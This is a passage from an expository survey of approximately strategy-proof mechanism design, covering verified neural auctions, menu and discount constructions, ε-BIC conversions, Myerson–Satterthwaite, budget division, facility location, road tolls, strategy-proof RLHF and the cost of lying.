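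Large language models developed the search procedures that proposed candidate rules. Only rules that passed the verifier were accepted, so the guarantee does not depend on the models' reasoning being correct. For three people on a circular road, the best verified rule has a ratio of at most 1.10747, compared with 1.25 for an earlier rule designed by hand. The same project proved that no strategy-proof rule can have a ratio below 1.0591. For two junctions joined by three equally long roads, the best verified rule has a ratio of at most 1.2028, and no strategy-proof rule can have a ratio below 1.0782.

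A separate search on the circular road found a rule with an estimated ratio of 1.0723. The search used ordinary rounded arithmetic, so this figure is less reliable than the certified ones.

### Menus that make truth optimal

A designer can avoid verification by offering each participant a menu. Suppose a seller offers one buyer a fixed list of bundles and prices, asks for her values, and gives her the best option according to the values she reports. Lying can't get her an option she likes better, so the mechanism is strategy-proof whatever is on the menu.

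With several bidders, each bidder's menu may depend on the others' bids but not on her own. In a second-price auction, for example, each bidder can either buy the item at the highest rival bid or get nothing and pay nothing. Every strategy-proof auction can be described by such menus, a result that *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) credits to Hammond (1979).

However, two bidders may choose the same item. Suppose each of two bidders can buy a painting for half of the other's bid. If they truthfully bid their values of 0.8 and 0.6, their prices are 0.3 and 0.4, and both want to buy. The auctioneer cannot just take the painting away from one of them or share it out, because a bidder could then overstate her value to raise her rival's price until the rival no longer wants the painting.

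GemNet, the system that Wang and colleagues built, trains a separate network for each bidder that sees only the others' bids and produces a menu, usually with 300 options. Training rewards revenue and penalises conflicting choices, but a few conflicts remain. The system removes them by changing prices:

1. Take a grid of possible bids, and fix the rivals' bids at one grid point.
2. For each value the bidder might have, work out what her rivals would choose and which of her own options conflict with their choices.
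3. Find the smallest price changes that make her always prefer an option without a conflict.
4. Repeat for the other grid points and the other bidders.

A solution always exists, because the program can raise prices until the bidder prefers to buy nothing. The price changes depend only on the rivals' bids, so she cannot influence them by lying.

Real bids usually fall between grid points. With two items and steps of 0.01, each of a bidder's values is within 0.005 of the nearest grid point. Moving from that grid point to her true values therefore changes the difference in value between two bundles by at most 0.01. The menus change too, but Wang and colleagues can bound how fast they change. They require the preferred option at the grid point to be ahead by a margin large enough to keep it ahead at every nearby bid.

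With two bidders and two items, a direct version of this procedure requires solving 10,000 integer programs that take nearly three hours each, or about three years in total. Much of this work is unnecessary because the menus at most grid points have no conflicts and a bidder would never choose most of the options. Skipping these cases leaves about 3,500 programs that take roughly one second each, or about an hour in total.

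For two bidders and five items with uniform values, GemNet earned 2.31, compared with 2.28 for the best earlier strategy-proof network and 2.44 for RegretNet, which had an estimated regret of 0.0015. The earlier strategy-proof network learns a variant of VCG that gives some bidders more weight and adds fixed bonuses to some outcomes. All auctions of that form are strategy-proof, but not all strategy-proof auctions have that form, whereas a large enough set of menus can approximate any strategy-proof auction.

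### Restoring truthfulness with one buyer

A menu can also make an existing near-truthful mechanism for one buyer exactly truthful. The seller lists every bundle-price pair the mechanism might produce and lets the buyer choose, though revenue may fall sharply.

For example, suppose a basic version of a product costs $1 and a premium version costs $2. A buyer values the basic version at $1.05 and the premium version at $2. If she reports truthfully, the mechanism sells her the premium version, so her regret is only 5 cents. But if she can choose freely, she takes the basic version, and the seller receives $1 instead of $2.

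Discounting every option by the same percentage solves this problem. If both prices fall by 10%, the basic version costs $0.90 and gives her a surplus of $0.15, while the premium version costs $1.80 and gives her $0.20. She now chooses the premium version, because the discount saves her more on the more expensive option.

Balseiro, Besbes and Castro (2021), in *Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, note that researchers often attribute the general argument to Noam Nisan. Let w(t, s) be the value that a buyer of type t places on what the mechanism gives for the report s, and let p(s) be its price. If no type can gain more than ε by lying, then

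w(t, t) − p(t) ≥ w(t, s) − p(s) − ε.

The seller now multiplies every price by 1 − δ. If type t chooses the option meant for type s, she must like it at least as much as her own:

w(t, s) − (1 − δ)p(s) ≥ w(t, t) − (1 − δ)p(t).

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives δp(s) ≥ δp(t) − ε, or

p(s) ≥ p(t) − ε/δ.

Before the discount, the option she chooses therefore costs at most ε/δ less than the one the mechanism intended for her. If the original mechanism earns R on average from truthful reports, the new one earns at least

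(1 − δ)(R − ε/δ).

A large discount reduces revenue directly, while a small one lets buyers switch to much cheaper options. A simple compromise is δ = √ε. With R = 0.55 and a regret of ε = 0.0001, the discount is 1% and the guaranteed revenue is 0.99 × 0.54, or about 0.535. With ε = 0.01, the discount is 10% and the guarantee is 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. The best choice, δ = √(ε/R), guarantees (√R − √ε)², which is only slightly higher at ε = 0.01, about 0.412.

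With one buyer there are no rivals' types to average over, so Bayesian incentive compatibility and strategy-proofness are the same condition, as *Multi-Item Mechanisms without Item-Independence* (2019) points out. The discounted menu is therefore exactly strategy-proof for any distribution of the buyer's type, but the revenue guarantee depends on the distribution because R is an average over it.

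The guarantee also requires that no type can gain more than ε, so the average regret from a test cannot serve as ε. If that average is 0.0001 but some types can gain 0.01, the seller cannot count on earning 0.535. With one buyer, the true average regret over all types would also be enough, because the derivation holds for each type with its own regret in place of ε. *Approximation Schemes for a Unit-Demand Buyer with Independent Items via Symmetries* (2019) uses an averaged bound of this kind. But a test only estimates the true average, and the estimate may be too low.

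Even with a valid ε, the revenue guarantee can be too weak to be useful. One of the networks that Curry and colleagues trained sold two items to one buyer for an average of 0.569, and the highest certified regret in their sample was 0.014. If that were the highest regret of any type, the best discount would guarantee revenue of only 0.40. Selling the two items separately at 1/2 each earns 0.50 on average and is exactly strategy-proof. The discounted menu might earn more than 0.40, but the seller would have to measure its revenue to find out.

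The same bound limits what a seller can gain by giving up exact truthfulness. If the best truthful mechanism earns 0.55, a mechanism with regret of at most 0.0001 can earn no more than (√0.55 + √0.0001)², or about 0.565. For a single item, Balseiro and colleagues found that the largest possible gain usually shrinks faster than √ε. The gain is proportional to ε^(2/3) when revenue varies smoothly with price near the revenue-maximizing price.

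Discounts also protect revenue from other small errors. A seller who charges $1 to buyers with values of $1 loses every sale if their values fall to $0.99, but a price of $0.98 still sells to all of them. *The Root of Revenue Continuity* (2025) extends this to menus of any number of goods. If revenue is at most 1, a suitable discount limits the loss to 0.02 as long as buyers' values shift by no more than 0.0001 on average. *Complex Menus in Discriminatory Pricing* (2026) applies the same calculation to buyers who may not bother to read a long menu, replacing the regret with the effort of reading.

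### Restoring truthfulness with several bidders

A discount alone does not work with several bidders, because two may choose the same item from their discounted menus. Their choices would also change the distribution of reports the mechanism receives, and each bidder's expected outcome depends on that distribution. The known conversions deal with both problems but achieve only Bayesian incentive compatibility.

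The main method, *replica–surrogate matching*, lets a bidder compete under another type that would serve her better. Cai, Oikonomou and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction*, trace its use for revenue to Daskalakis and Weinberg. For each bidder, it works roughly as follows:

1. Draw some random types from the prior and add the bidder's reported type to them. These are the *replicas*.
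2. Draw a second set of random types, the *surrogates*.
3. Work out how much each replica would gain on average if the original mechanism, with discounted prices, treated it as each surrogate.
4. Match replicas to surrogates so that the total gain is as large as possible, and charge the bidder a VCG payment for her surrogate.
5. Run the original mechanism at the discounted prices, with her surrogate's type in place of her own.

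The matching is a VCG auction in which the replicas compete for surrogates, so the bidder has no reason to lie. The surrogates come from the prior, so her rivals face the same distribution of types as before. With n bidders and a discount of √ε, the revenue loss is at most √ε times the original revenue plus an amount proportional to n√ε.

Computing the average in step 3 exactly requires going through every combination of the rivals' types, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of bidders. Estimating the average from samples would be much faster, but any error in the estimate can destroy exact truthfulness. Two surrogates that are equally good for a bidder may receive different estimates, and she could then gain by lying to change which one she gets.

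Cai and colleagues avoid estimating the averages by using a *Bernoulli factory*, a procedure that turns flips of a coin with an unknown bias into flips of a coin whose bias is a chosen function of the unknown one. This lets them draw a matching with exactly the right probabilities, using only samples. Their conversion loses revenue proportional to n√ε and applies whenever bidders can opt out. A second version covers other settings and loses revenue proportional to nmε, where m is the largest number of types any bidder can have, but it requires full knowledge of the prior.

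These conversions can reduce efficiency, but the one in *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss* (Conitzer, Feng and colleagues, 2020) does not. It draws an arrow from each type to every other type whose outcome the first type likes at least as much as its own. If the arrows form a loop that includes a strict preference, each type in the loop takes the outcome and payment of the next, which makes none of them worse off. When no such loop remains, the procedure lowers payments until no type envies another. Revenue falls by at most ε times the total number of types across all bidders.

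Restoring exact strategy-proofness while keeping full efficiency can cost the seller a great deal of revenue. In a slight variation on an example by Conitzer and colleagues, a product comes in 1,000 versions and there are 1,000 equally likely types of buyer. A buyer of type j values version j at j tenths of a cent plus a tiny extra amount, values version j − 1 at exactly j tenths of a cent, and has no use for the others. The seller assigns version j to type j and charges j tenths of a cent for it, earning about 50 cents on average. Almost every buyer could gain about a tenth of a cent by claiming to be the type below.

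To keep buyer 2 on version 2, the seller must cut that version's price almost to version 1's. Version 2 then attracts buyer 3, so the price of version 3 must fall too, and so on for each higher version. Every version ends up costing about a tenth of a cent, and the seller loses nearly all the revenue. If the seller instead lets buyers choose at the original prices, almost all of them move down one version, but the average payment falls by only about a tenth of a cent. Efficiency falls only by the tiny extra amounts.

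The number of types is also an obstacle in auctions of many items. Suppose two bidders each have ten possible values per item, and ε is 0.0001. With two items there are 200 types in total, so the efficiency-preserving conversion loses at most 0.02. With five items there are 200,000 types and the bound rises to 20, which is useless if each item is worth at most 1. Gonczarowski and Weinberg (2018), in *The Sample Complexity of Up-to-ε Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization*, note that the number of samples needed to run a conversion for several bidders generally grows exponentially with the number of items. They leave open whether a better method exists when item values are independent.

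Trained networks are harder to convert because RegretNet's training reduces average regret, while most conversions need a limit on regret for every type. The method of Conitzer and colleagues also works with average regret if all types are equally likely. They proved that for other distributions, no conversion can always preserve efficiency and nearly all the revenue, even with a single bidder. In 2024, Wang and colleagues knew of no method that turns low average regret into exact strategy-proofness with several bidders. A designer who needs that guarantee for an auction of several items is therefore better off starting with menus than repairing a trained RegretNet.

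## What exact truthfulness costs in efficiency and revenue

Converting a near-truthful mechanism into an exactly truthful one usually reduces efficiency or revenue. To judge whether the conversion is worthwhile, a designer also needs to know how much better the near-truthful mechanism was than an exactly truthful one. We can calculate this by hand for one buyer and one seller.

### One buyer and one seller

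A seller owns an item that is worth c to him, and a buyer values it at v. Each knows only their own number, and both numbers are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A trade creates a gain of v − c, so the efficient rule is to trade whenever v is above c. A positive difference of x has density 1 − x, so the largest possible average gain is

∫₀¹ x(1 − x) dx = 1/6.

A simple strategy-proof rule posts a price of 1/2, and the two trade if both accept it, which happens a quarter of the time. The average gain from a trade is then 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, so the expected gain is 1/8, or 75% of the maximum.

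No deterministic strategy-proof rule does better if neither trader may lose by taking part and nobody subsidises them. Let p be the highest cost at which a seller can trade with a buyer of value 1. Every seller who trades with this buyer must receive at least p, because he could claim a cost just below p. With no subsidy, this buyer must therefore pay at least p. The price a buyer pays a given seller cannot depend on her own report, so any other buyer who trades with him also pays at least p. Every trade therefore has c ≤ p ≤ v, and a posted price of p would allow all of these trades. Its average gain from trade is p(1 − p)/2, which is highest at p = 1/2.

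Suppose each trader reports a number, and they trade at the midpoint of the two numbers if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. If both are honest, this rule achieves the full expected gain from trade of 1/6. But a buyer with value v who faces an honest seller does best to report two thirds of v, which raises her expected utility from v²/4 to v²/3.

If both traders act strategically, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer reports 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller reports 2c/3 + 1/4. The seller's reports are then uniform between 1/4 and 11/12. If the buyer raises her report r slightly, she gains some extra trades worth v − r each, but she also pays half of the increase on every trade she would have made anyway. These effects balance when

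v − r = (r − 1/4)/2,

which gives r = 2v/3 + 1/12. The seller's calculation is similar. They now trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4, and the average gain is

∫ x(1 − x) dx from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64,

or about 84% of the maximum.

A designer who assumed honest reports would expect split-the-difference to beat the posted price by 25 percentage points, but in this equilibrium the advantage is only 9. Other equilibria are worse. In one, buyers always report 0 and sellers always report 1, so nobody trades, and neither side can gain by changing its report alone.

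### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that changing the rule cannot avoid this kind of loss. If the two values are independent and their ranges overlap, so that trade is sometimes efficient and sometimes not, no mechanism has an equilibrium with fully efficient trade unless an outsider subsidises it or some trader expects to lose by taking part.

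By the revelation principle, it is enough to consider Bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms. If trade is efficient in the uniform example, a buyer with value v trades with probability v. A buyer with a slightly higher value could submit the same report and gain the difference in value whenever trade occurred. Expected utility must therefore rise with value at a rate equal to the probability of trade. A buyer with value 0 gets at least zero, so a buyer with value v gets at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same argument, sellers must also get at least 1/6 on average. Together they must get at least 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider would have to contribute the other 1/6.

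If the buyer and seller trade only when v − c is at least 1/4, each needs an average gain of 9/128. Together these come to 9/64, which equals the average gain those trades create. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, for these uniform values, no unsubsidised mechanism with voluntary participation can produce a higher average total gain in equilibrium.

Of the posted price's 25% shortfall, about 16 points are unavoidable for any mechanism in equilibrium, and the other 9 result from requiring strategy-proofness. Relaxing that requirement to Bayesian incentive compatibility brings a small gain. A near-truthful rule can achieve more than 84% only if some traders forgo profitable lies.

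### Mixing two rules

A designer can also compromise by collecting the reports and then choosing between the rules at random, using split-the-difference with probability β and the posted price otherwise. If both traders are honest, the average gain from trade is 1/8 + β/24. The highest interim gain from lying is β/12, for a buyer with value 1 or a seller with cost 0. With β = 0.12, no trader can gain more than 0.01 on average by lying, and efficiency rises from 75% to 78%.

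Mixing reduces the gain from lying but not the size of the lie. A buyer with value 1 who faces an honest seller still does best to report 2/3, however small β is, because the posted price gives the same outcome for reports of 2/3 and 1. The compromise therefore helps only if people won't lie for small gains.

Mennle and Seuken studied such compromises for rules that use people's preference orders to set a lottery over outcomes. They defined a rule's *manipulability* as the smallest ε for which it is ε-strategy-proof, and its *deficit* as its largest shortfall, at any type profile, from the best possible score on some other goal. They proved that when two rules are mixed, the mixture's manipulability and deficit are each no higher than the weighted average of the two rules' values.

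The *Pareto frontier* is the set of rules with the lowest possible deficit for their manipulability. Because a designer can always mix two rules, the frontier is convex, so the first small relaxation of strategy-proofness reduces the deficit at least as much as any later relaxation of the same size. Mennle and Seuken also showed that the frontier consists of finitely many straight segments. A designer can therefore find the best rule at each corner with a linear program and mix the rules at neighbouring corners to get the rest of the frontier.

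Suppose three voters choose among three candidates, and the goal is to elect a candidate with the most first-choice votes. One end of the frontier is random dictatorship, which elects the favourite of a randomly chosen voter and is strategy-proof. Its worst case is a 2–1 split, when it elects the minority's favourite a third of the time. The winner then has an average of 5/9 of the first-choice votes instead of 2/3, so the deficit is 1/9. The other end is plurality with random tie-breaking, which has no deficit but a manipulability of 1/3. The frontier here is a straight line, and an equal mix of the two mechanisms has half the manipulability of plurality and half the deficit of random dictatorship.

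If the goal is instead to elect a candidate whom as few voters as possible rank last, the frontier has corners at manipulabilities of 0, 1/21, 1/12 and 1/2. The strategy-proof rule, at manipulability 0, picks two candidates at random and holds a majority vote between them. At the two middle corners, the computer found rules that have no simple description and that a designer could not get by mixing the rules at the ends.

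Mennle and Seuken computed frontiers for up to 18 voters. The curves seem to approach an L shape as the number of voters grows, and they conjecture that this holds in the limit. If so, relaxing strategy-proofness very slightly would remove almost the entire deficit. Their deficit measures how well the outcome fits the true preferences when everyone reports truthfully, so it is comparable to the 1/6 in the trading example, not the 9/64.

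### Dividing a budget

Brandl and co-authors proved in 2021 that no strategy-proof rule for dividing a budget can combine efficiency with even minimal fairness. The utilitarian rule is strategy-proof, but it spends everything on the most approved project, so 51 voters can leave the other 49 with nothing. The conditional utilitarian rule, which is also strategy-proof, gives each voter an equal share of the budget and spends it on whichever of her approved projects is most popular overall. This protects minorities, but another division may be better for everyone.

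The Nash product rule avoids these drawbacks, but it lets a voter gain by lying, up to at most double her utility. Aziz and colleagues prove this limit as follows. Suppose a lie changes the division from p to q. Because p maximises the product of the voters' utilities, the ratios uⱼ(q)/uⱼ(p) add up to at most n over all n voters. One voter's report can reduce the product of the others' utilities by at most a factor of e, about 2.72, so the others' ratios add up to more than n − 2. This leaves less than 2 for the liar. Similarly, no group can lie in a way that more than doubles the utility of every member.

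A voter can come close to this limit by lying. Suppose there are six voters and five projects, a to e. Three voters approve acd, abd and abc respectively, a fourth approves bcde, and the other two approve only e. If everyone is honest, the rule spends half the budget on a and half on e, and every voter has a utility of 1/2. If the fourth voter hides her approval of e, the rule spends 1/3 on e and 1/6 on each of the other projects. She approves every project except a, so her utility rises to 5/6, which is 1.67 times what she gets by being honest. In a version of this example with 20 voters, the ratio is 1.9.

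Aziz and colleagues also show that a designer cannot get below 2 by adjusting the rule slightly. The same limit applies to every rule that maximises a sum of strictly concave functions of the voters' utilities, and to every rule that satisfies the strongest fairness condition that the Nash rule meets. It also applies to efficient rules that meet a milder fairness condition and three basic requirements, one of which is treating all voters alike.

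Mixing can reduce the ratio, but it makes spending depend much less on the votes. With ten projects, a designer could bring the ratio down to between 1.2 and 1.33 by giving the Nash rule a weight of 1/11 and dividing the other ten elevenths of the budget equally among all projects, regardless of the votes.

To see how much voters could gain in less extreme cases, Aziz and colleagues sampled 1,000 profiles from each of three models of preferences, with 100 voters and ten projects in each profile. For each profile, they found the highest ratio that any voter could achieve. The table shows the range of results across the three models.

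| Rule | Share of profiles where some voter can gain | Average of the highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 100% | 1.11–1.18 |
| Fair utilitarian | 70–92% | 1.10–1.17 |
| Egalitarian | 97–100% | 1.73–1.74 |
| Maximum payment | 89–99% | 1.29–2.52 |

The fair utilitarian rule, another efficient rule that gives each voter control of an equal share, did slightly better on average than the Nash rule. But its highest ratio in the simulations was typically between 2 and 3, versus about 1.5 for the Nash rule. Its worst-case ratio also grows with the number of voters. Under the maximum payment rule, one voter could have multiplied her utility by 37.

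Budget division therefore benefits greatly from relaxing strategy-proofness. The Nash rule combines efficiency and fairness in a way that no strategy-proof rule can. In the simulations, voters usually gained less than 20% from their best lie, but at practically every profile some voter could gain by lying. If voters do hide projects they like, the division will be efficient and fair only for the preferences they report.

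### Placing two facilities

Suppose a town must place two facilities along a road, and each person wants to be close to one of them. Among strategy-proof rules that don't use chance, the one with the best worst-case guarantee on total distance places the facilities at the leftmost and rightmost reported locations. If one person lives at 0 km, 98 people live at 1 km and one lives at 10 km, this rule places the facilities at 0 km and 10 km, for a total distance of 98 km. Placing them at 1 km and 10 km would reduce the total to 1 km. With n people, the rule's total can be as much as n − 2 times the smallest possible.

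Relaxing strategy-proofness does not by itself solve this problem. In *Constant-Approximate and Constant-Strategyproof Two-Facility Location*, Fullerton, Hu and Plaxton (2025) considered rules under which lying cannot reduce anyone's distance by more than a constant factor. For deterministic rules that keep the facilities on the road, the worst-case total distance still grows in proportion to the number of people.

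They therefore also allowed facilities to stand away from the road. Their rule finds the locations on the road that minimize total travel distance, then sets each facility back from the road by that minimum divided by the number of people it serves. Each facility's users together travel an extra distance equal to the minimum, so with two facilities the total is at most three times the minimum.

The setback reduces the gain from lying. Suppose people live at −10, 0, 0 and 10.1. The best locations on the road are 0 and 10.1, which leaves the leftmost person 10 from a facility. If she claims to live at −10.2, the best locations become −10.2 and 0, and her distance falls to 0.2. With setbacks, she would travel 13.3 if she told the truth and 10.3 if she lied, so lying would still shorten her trip, but only by about a quarter. The proven limit is much weaker. It allows a lie to divide a person's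 distance by as much as 11.2, and a rule that permitted such gains would hardly count as near-truthful.

A randomized strategy-proof mechanism can avoid the linear growth. In 2010, Lu and co-authors introduced the Proportional mechanism, which picks one person at random, picks a second with probability proportional to her distance from the first, and builds a facility at each of their locations. Its expected total distance is at most four times the minimum. This was the best known guarantee until Ma and Peng (2026) reduced it to 11/3, about 3.67, in *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location*.

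Their improvement also comes from mixing. They introduced a second mechanism, Global Pair, which picks a pair of people with probability proportional to the distance between them. Its worst-case ratio is also 4, but the two mechanisms do badly in different situations. Let h be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far people live from their nearest facility in the best solution, compared with the distance between the two facilities. The Proportional mechanism's ratio is at most 4 − h/2, and Global Pair's is at most 3 + h. If the designer uses the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, the ratio is at most

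(2/3)(4 − h/2) + (1/3)(3 + h) = 11/3,

whatever h is. Both mechanisms are strategy-proof on a road, in the plane and in any other Euclidean space, so their mixture is too. In the example with 100 people, its expected total distance is about 2.2 km, compared with 98 km for the deterministic rule.

The setback rule's guarantee of 3 is only slightly better than that of the exactly strategy-proof mixture, and the rule needs land away from the road. Ma and Peng also proved that no strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee a ratio below about 1.21. This bound does not rule out better strategy-proof mechanisms, and one of them might remove the setback rule's small advantage.

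### Time slots for road tolls

Designers may also relax strategy-proofness to make a mechanism simpler. Sakai and Kawase (2026), in *Coarse Preference Reporting in the Bottleneck Model*, studied an operator who schedules vehicles through a bottleneck. Each driver has a preferred arrival time and dislikes arriving earlier or later. A VCG mechanism would work, but it needs exact reports and a separate payment calculation for each driver. In their mechanism, drivers instead choose from a menu of time slots. The operator minimises the total cost of early and late arrivals, measured against the chosen slots, and charges a toll that depends on the arrival time.

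The toll keeps drivers honest about their preferred arrival times. Suppose 720 drivers have preferred times spread evenly between 8:00 and 14:00, and the road can handle 1.5 vehicles a minute, so the operator needs eight hours to get everyone through. If drivers mind arriving early as much as arriving late, she schedules arrivals from 7:00 to 15:00, in order of preferred time. A driver who wants to arrive at 8:00 is sent through at 7:00. Without a toll, he could claim to prefer 8:45 and arrive at exactly 8:00. Narrower arrival slots would not remove this incentive to lie.

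The toll makes 8:00 more expensive than 7:00. If reports were exact, each driver's assigned time would minimise the sum of his delay cost and toll, so he would have no reason to lie. Time slots move drivers slightly away from that minimum, but total cost changes very little near it. Sakai and Kawase proved that, under certain conditions on demand and delay costs, the largest gain from lying shrinks with the square of the slot width. The efficiency loss shrinks at the same rate, so halving the width divides both by about four.

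In simulations where more drivers wanted to arrive in the middle of the day, the efficiency loss was 0.25% with 6-minute slots, 1.5% with 15-minute slots and 6.1% with 30-minute slots. With slots of 15 minutes or less, no driver could gain more than 1% of the average driver's cost by lying. Sakai and Kawase also simulated drivers who lied whenever it benefited them. Fewer than 4% lied, and the efficiency loss still shrank with the square of the slot width. This is stronger evidence for the mechanism than results from honest reports alone.

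The relaxation simplifies the mechanism, with a small drawback. It does not improve efficiency, because exact reports would allow a fully efficient schedule. The theory assumes each driver is too small to affect the toll, so it applies better to a busy road than to a runway shared by a few airlines.

### Revenue from one buyer

Suppose a buyer's value for an item is uniform between $0 and $100. The strategy-proof mechanism with the highest average revenue posts a price of $50 and earns $25 on average. If the buyer will report truthfully unless lying gains her more than $1, the seller can charge her the value she reports if it is between $50 and $51, and $51 if it is higher. She can then save at most $1 by understating her value, and average revenue rises to about $25.50. If she instead reports $50 whenever her value is above $50, average revenue falls back to $25.

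The discount argument from the previous section limits the seller's gain from such a relaxation to the order of √ε, where ε is the largest gain from lying that the mechanism allows. The sharper limit that Balseiro and colleagues found depends on how quickly revenue falls as the price moves away from the best posted price p*. If the loss is proportional to |p − p*|^α near p*, the seller's largest possible gain is of the order of

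ε^(α/(2α − 1)),

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. With values uniform between 0 and 1, revenue at price p is p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)². So α is 2, which gives the rate of ε^(2/3) mentioned earlier. For a sharply peaked revenue curve, α is close to 1 and the gain is close to proportional to ε. For a very flat one, it approaches √ε.

To gain this much, the seller has to use lotteries, which give some buyers the item only with a certain probability. Deterministic mechanisms like the $51 example gain only in proportion to ε. If ε falls from 0.01 to 0.00001, the deterministic gain shrinks about a thousandfold, but ε^(2/3) shrinks only a hundredfold. A posted price is optimal when ε is zero, but the optimal mechanism uses lotteries as soon as ε is positive.

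The gain is still small in absolute terms when ε is small. The calculation also favours the seller, because Balseiro and colleagues assume that a buyer with several reports within ε of her best chooses the one the seller prefers. With several bidders and one item, there may be little need to relax strategy-proofness, since the verified neural auctions described earlier come within 1% of the upper limit for deterministic strategy-proof auctions.

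### Learning from human feedback

Developers often train AI systems with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Annotators compare pairs of outputs, the developer estimates from their choices what people value, and the system learns to produce outputs that score highly on that estimate. If annotators disagree, each has a reason to exaggerate. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analysed this process as a mechanism without payments in which the outcome is the system's behaviour.

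Two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are provably not strategy-proof. Under one of them, a single strategic annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group by claiming a strong preference about a feature of the outputs that nobody, including her, cares about.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with k annotators, no strategy-proof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the highest possible average utility. Their proof translates the problem into voting, where the only strategy-proof rules, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, are those that follow one voter or choose between two fixed options. Suppose each of ten annotators has a different favourite behaviour, worth 1 to her and nothing to the others, and a compromise is worth 0.99 to everyone. A method that follows one annotator, even one chosen at random, achieves an average utility of 0.1, while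 the compromise would give 0.99.

They propose a method based on the median:

1. Estimate from each annotator's comparisons how much weight she gives to each feature of the outputs, along with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators, and work out how far the margins of error could move it.
3. Choose the behaviour with the best average utility in the worst case within those limits.

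Annotators gain nothing by exaggerating when the system uses the median of their weights. Suppose five annotators give formal language weights of 2, 1, 1, −1 and −1. The average is 0.4, which favours formality. If one of the annotators with a weight of −1 behaves as if the weight were −4, the average falls to −0.2 and the system becomes informal. The median is 1 in both cases.

An annotator's gain from lying is then at most of the order of κ√(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of comparisons she makes, d is the number of features, and κ is lower the better her comparisons cover the system's possible behaviours. Four times as many comparisons would halve this limit. The shortfall in average utility is at most of the order of

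√(d/k) + κ*k√(d/n),

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour. The first term falls as the number of annotators grows, but the second rises unless each of them also makes more comparisons. With ten times as many annotators, each would have to make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

These results assume that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others. In the example with ten annotators, the system could then give each of them what she wants without taking anything from the rest. This assumption matters more than the relaxation of strategy-proofness, because under it the method would be exactly strategy-proof with unlimited comparisons and would still approach the best average utility as the number of annotators grew. Annotators can gain slightly from lying only because the developer has to estimate preferences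 from limited data.

The median also does not reflect how strongly people feel. If three annotators give formality a weight of 1 and two give it −10, the median leads to formal language, although informal language would be much better on average. Even if everyone is honest, the method can therefore approach the best average utility only if the median and the average lead to the same choice for each feature.

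## Whether participants report truthfully when the gain is small

Most of the efficiency and revenue that near-truthful mechanisms add depends on participants reporting truthfully even when misreporting would benefit them slightly. Designers of real markets have relied on participants to do so. *Too smart for their own good* (Rosenfeld and Hassidim, 2020) describes how the Israeli market for medical internships replaced a truthful mechanism with a more efficient one that is only "almost" truthful.

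### What it costs to lie

Schummer (1999), in *Almost-dominant Strategy Implementation*, explains why a participant might report truthfully even when she could gain a little by lying. She may have to pay for information about the other participants, or spend effort working out the best lie, or she may value honesty for its own sake. If no lie at any type profile gains her more than $5 and finding a profitable lie costs $10, it makes sense for her to report truthfully.

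The argument that participants will report truthfully when they gain little by lying is strongest when that gain is limited at every type profile. Schummer objects to measures that allow a small chance of a very large gain, because these measures rely on no participant knowing more about the others than the designer expects.

A limit of $5 applies to everyone, but the cost of lying varies. A bank that already tracks its competitors has the information it needs, while a family that applies to schools once starts from nothing. Repetition also matters. Suppose a lie gains g each time, costs F to work out once, and costs c each time the participant uses it. Over K uses, it pays if

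K(g − c) > F.

If a lie gains a bidder 50 cents per auction and costs $1,000 to work out, with no cost per use, the bidder recovers the cost after 2,000 auctions. That would deter a collector who buys one painting a year, but an advertiser can enter 2,000 auctions in a day. A consultant or software company can also work out the lie once and sell it to many clients, so no single client bears the full cost.

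Moral cost, by contrast, belongs in c. If telling the lie feels worse than losing 50 cents, neither repetition nor software makes the lie worthwhile. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, show that if participants know one another's preferences and a condition on punishments holds, even an arbitrarily small preference for honesty means that a simple mechanism can achieve any outcome rule. But an arbitrarily small preference cannot outweigh a fixed gain of 50 cents, so the result does not show that people will be honest in an existing near-truthful mechanism.

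Song (2022), in *Approximate Bayesian Implementation and Exact Maxmin Implementation*, points out that a flat limit ε on gains suits a fixed moral cost of lying. If the moral cost grows with the size of the lie, the right limit is ε times that size. A flat limit hardly constrains how a mechanism treats similar types. In a single-item auction with ε = 0.01, a seller could always sell to a bidder who reports 0.500 and never to one who reports 0.515. With suitable payments, neither type would gain more than 0.01 by posing as the other.

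Song also offers a reason for honesty that does not depend on how much computation a profitable lie takes. Suppose participants are unsure how the others' types are distributed, and judge each report by the worst distribution they consider possible. A designer can set payments so that an honest participant gets the same utility whatever the others report. A liar's utility still depends on the others' reports, so a lie that would gain a little on average no longer looks attractive when judged by its worst case. This protection requires specially designed payments, and it may weaken as participants learn about one another.

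### A small gain from a large lie

A designer can get a very bad outcome even if each participant gains very little by lying, as happened to the monopolist whose buyers all understated their values. Suppose a city asks 1,000 residents whether they want a park, makes the park's size proportional to the share who say yes, and charges each resident who says yes $1. Every resident values a full-size park at $100, and a smaller one in proportion to its size.

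If everyone is honest, the city builds the full park and each resident comes out $99 ahead. A resident who falsely says no saves $1 and shrinks the park by a thousandth, which costs her 10 cents, so she gains 90 cents whatever the others say. Residents with no use for a park would gain nothing by claiming to want one, so 90 cents is the most anyone can gain by lying. That is less than 1% of what the park is worth to a resident who wants it.

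But she gains the 90 cents by claiming that she doesn't want a park at all. If everyone tells this lie, the city builds nothing and each resident is $99 worse off than if all had been honest. If lying costs each resident $1, the city builds the whole park, but if it costs 80 cents, there is no park. A designer who knows that ε is 90 cents but has only a rough idea of the cost of lying cannot predict which will happen.

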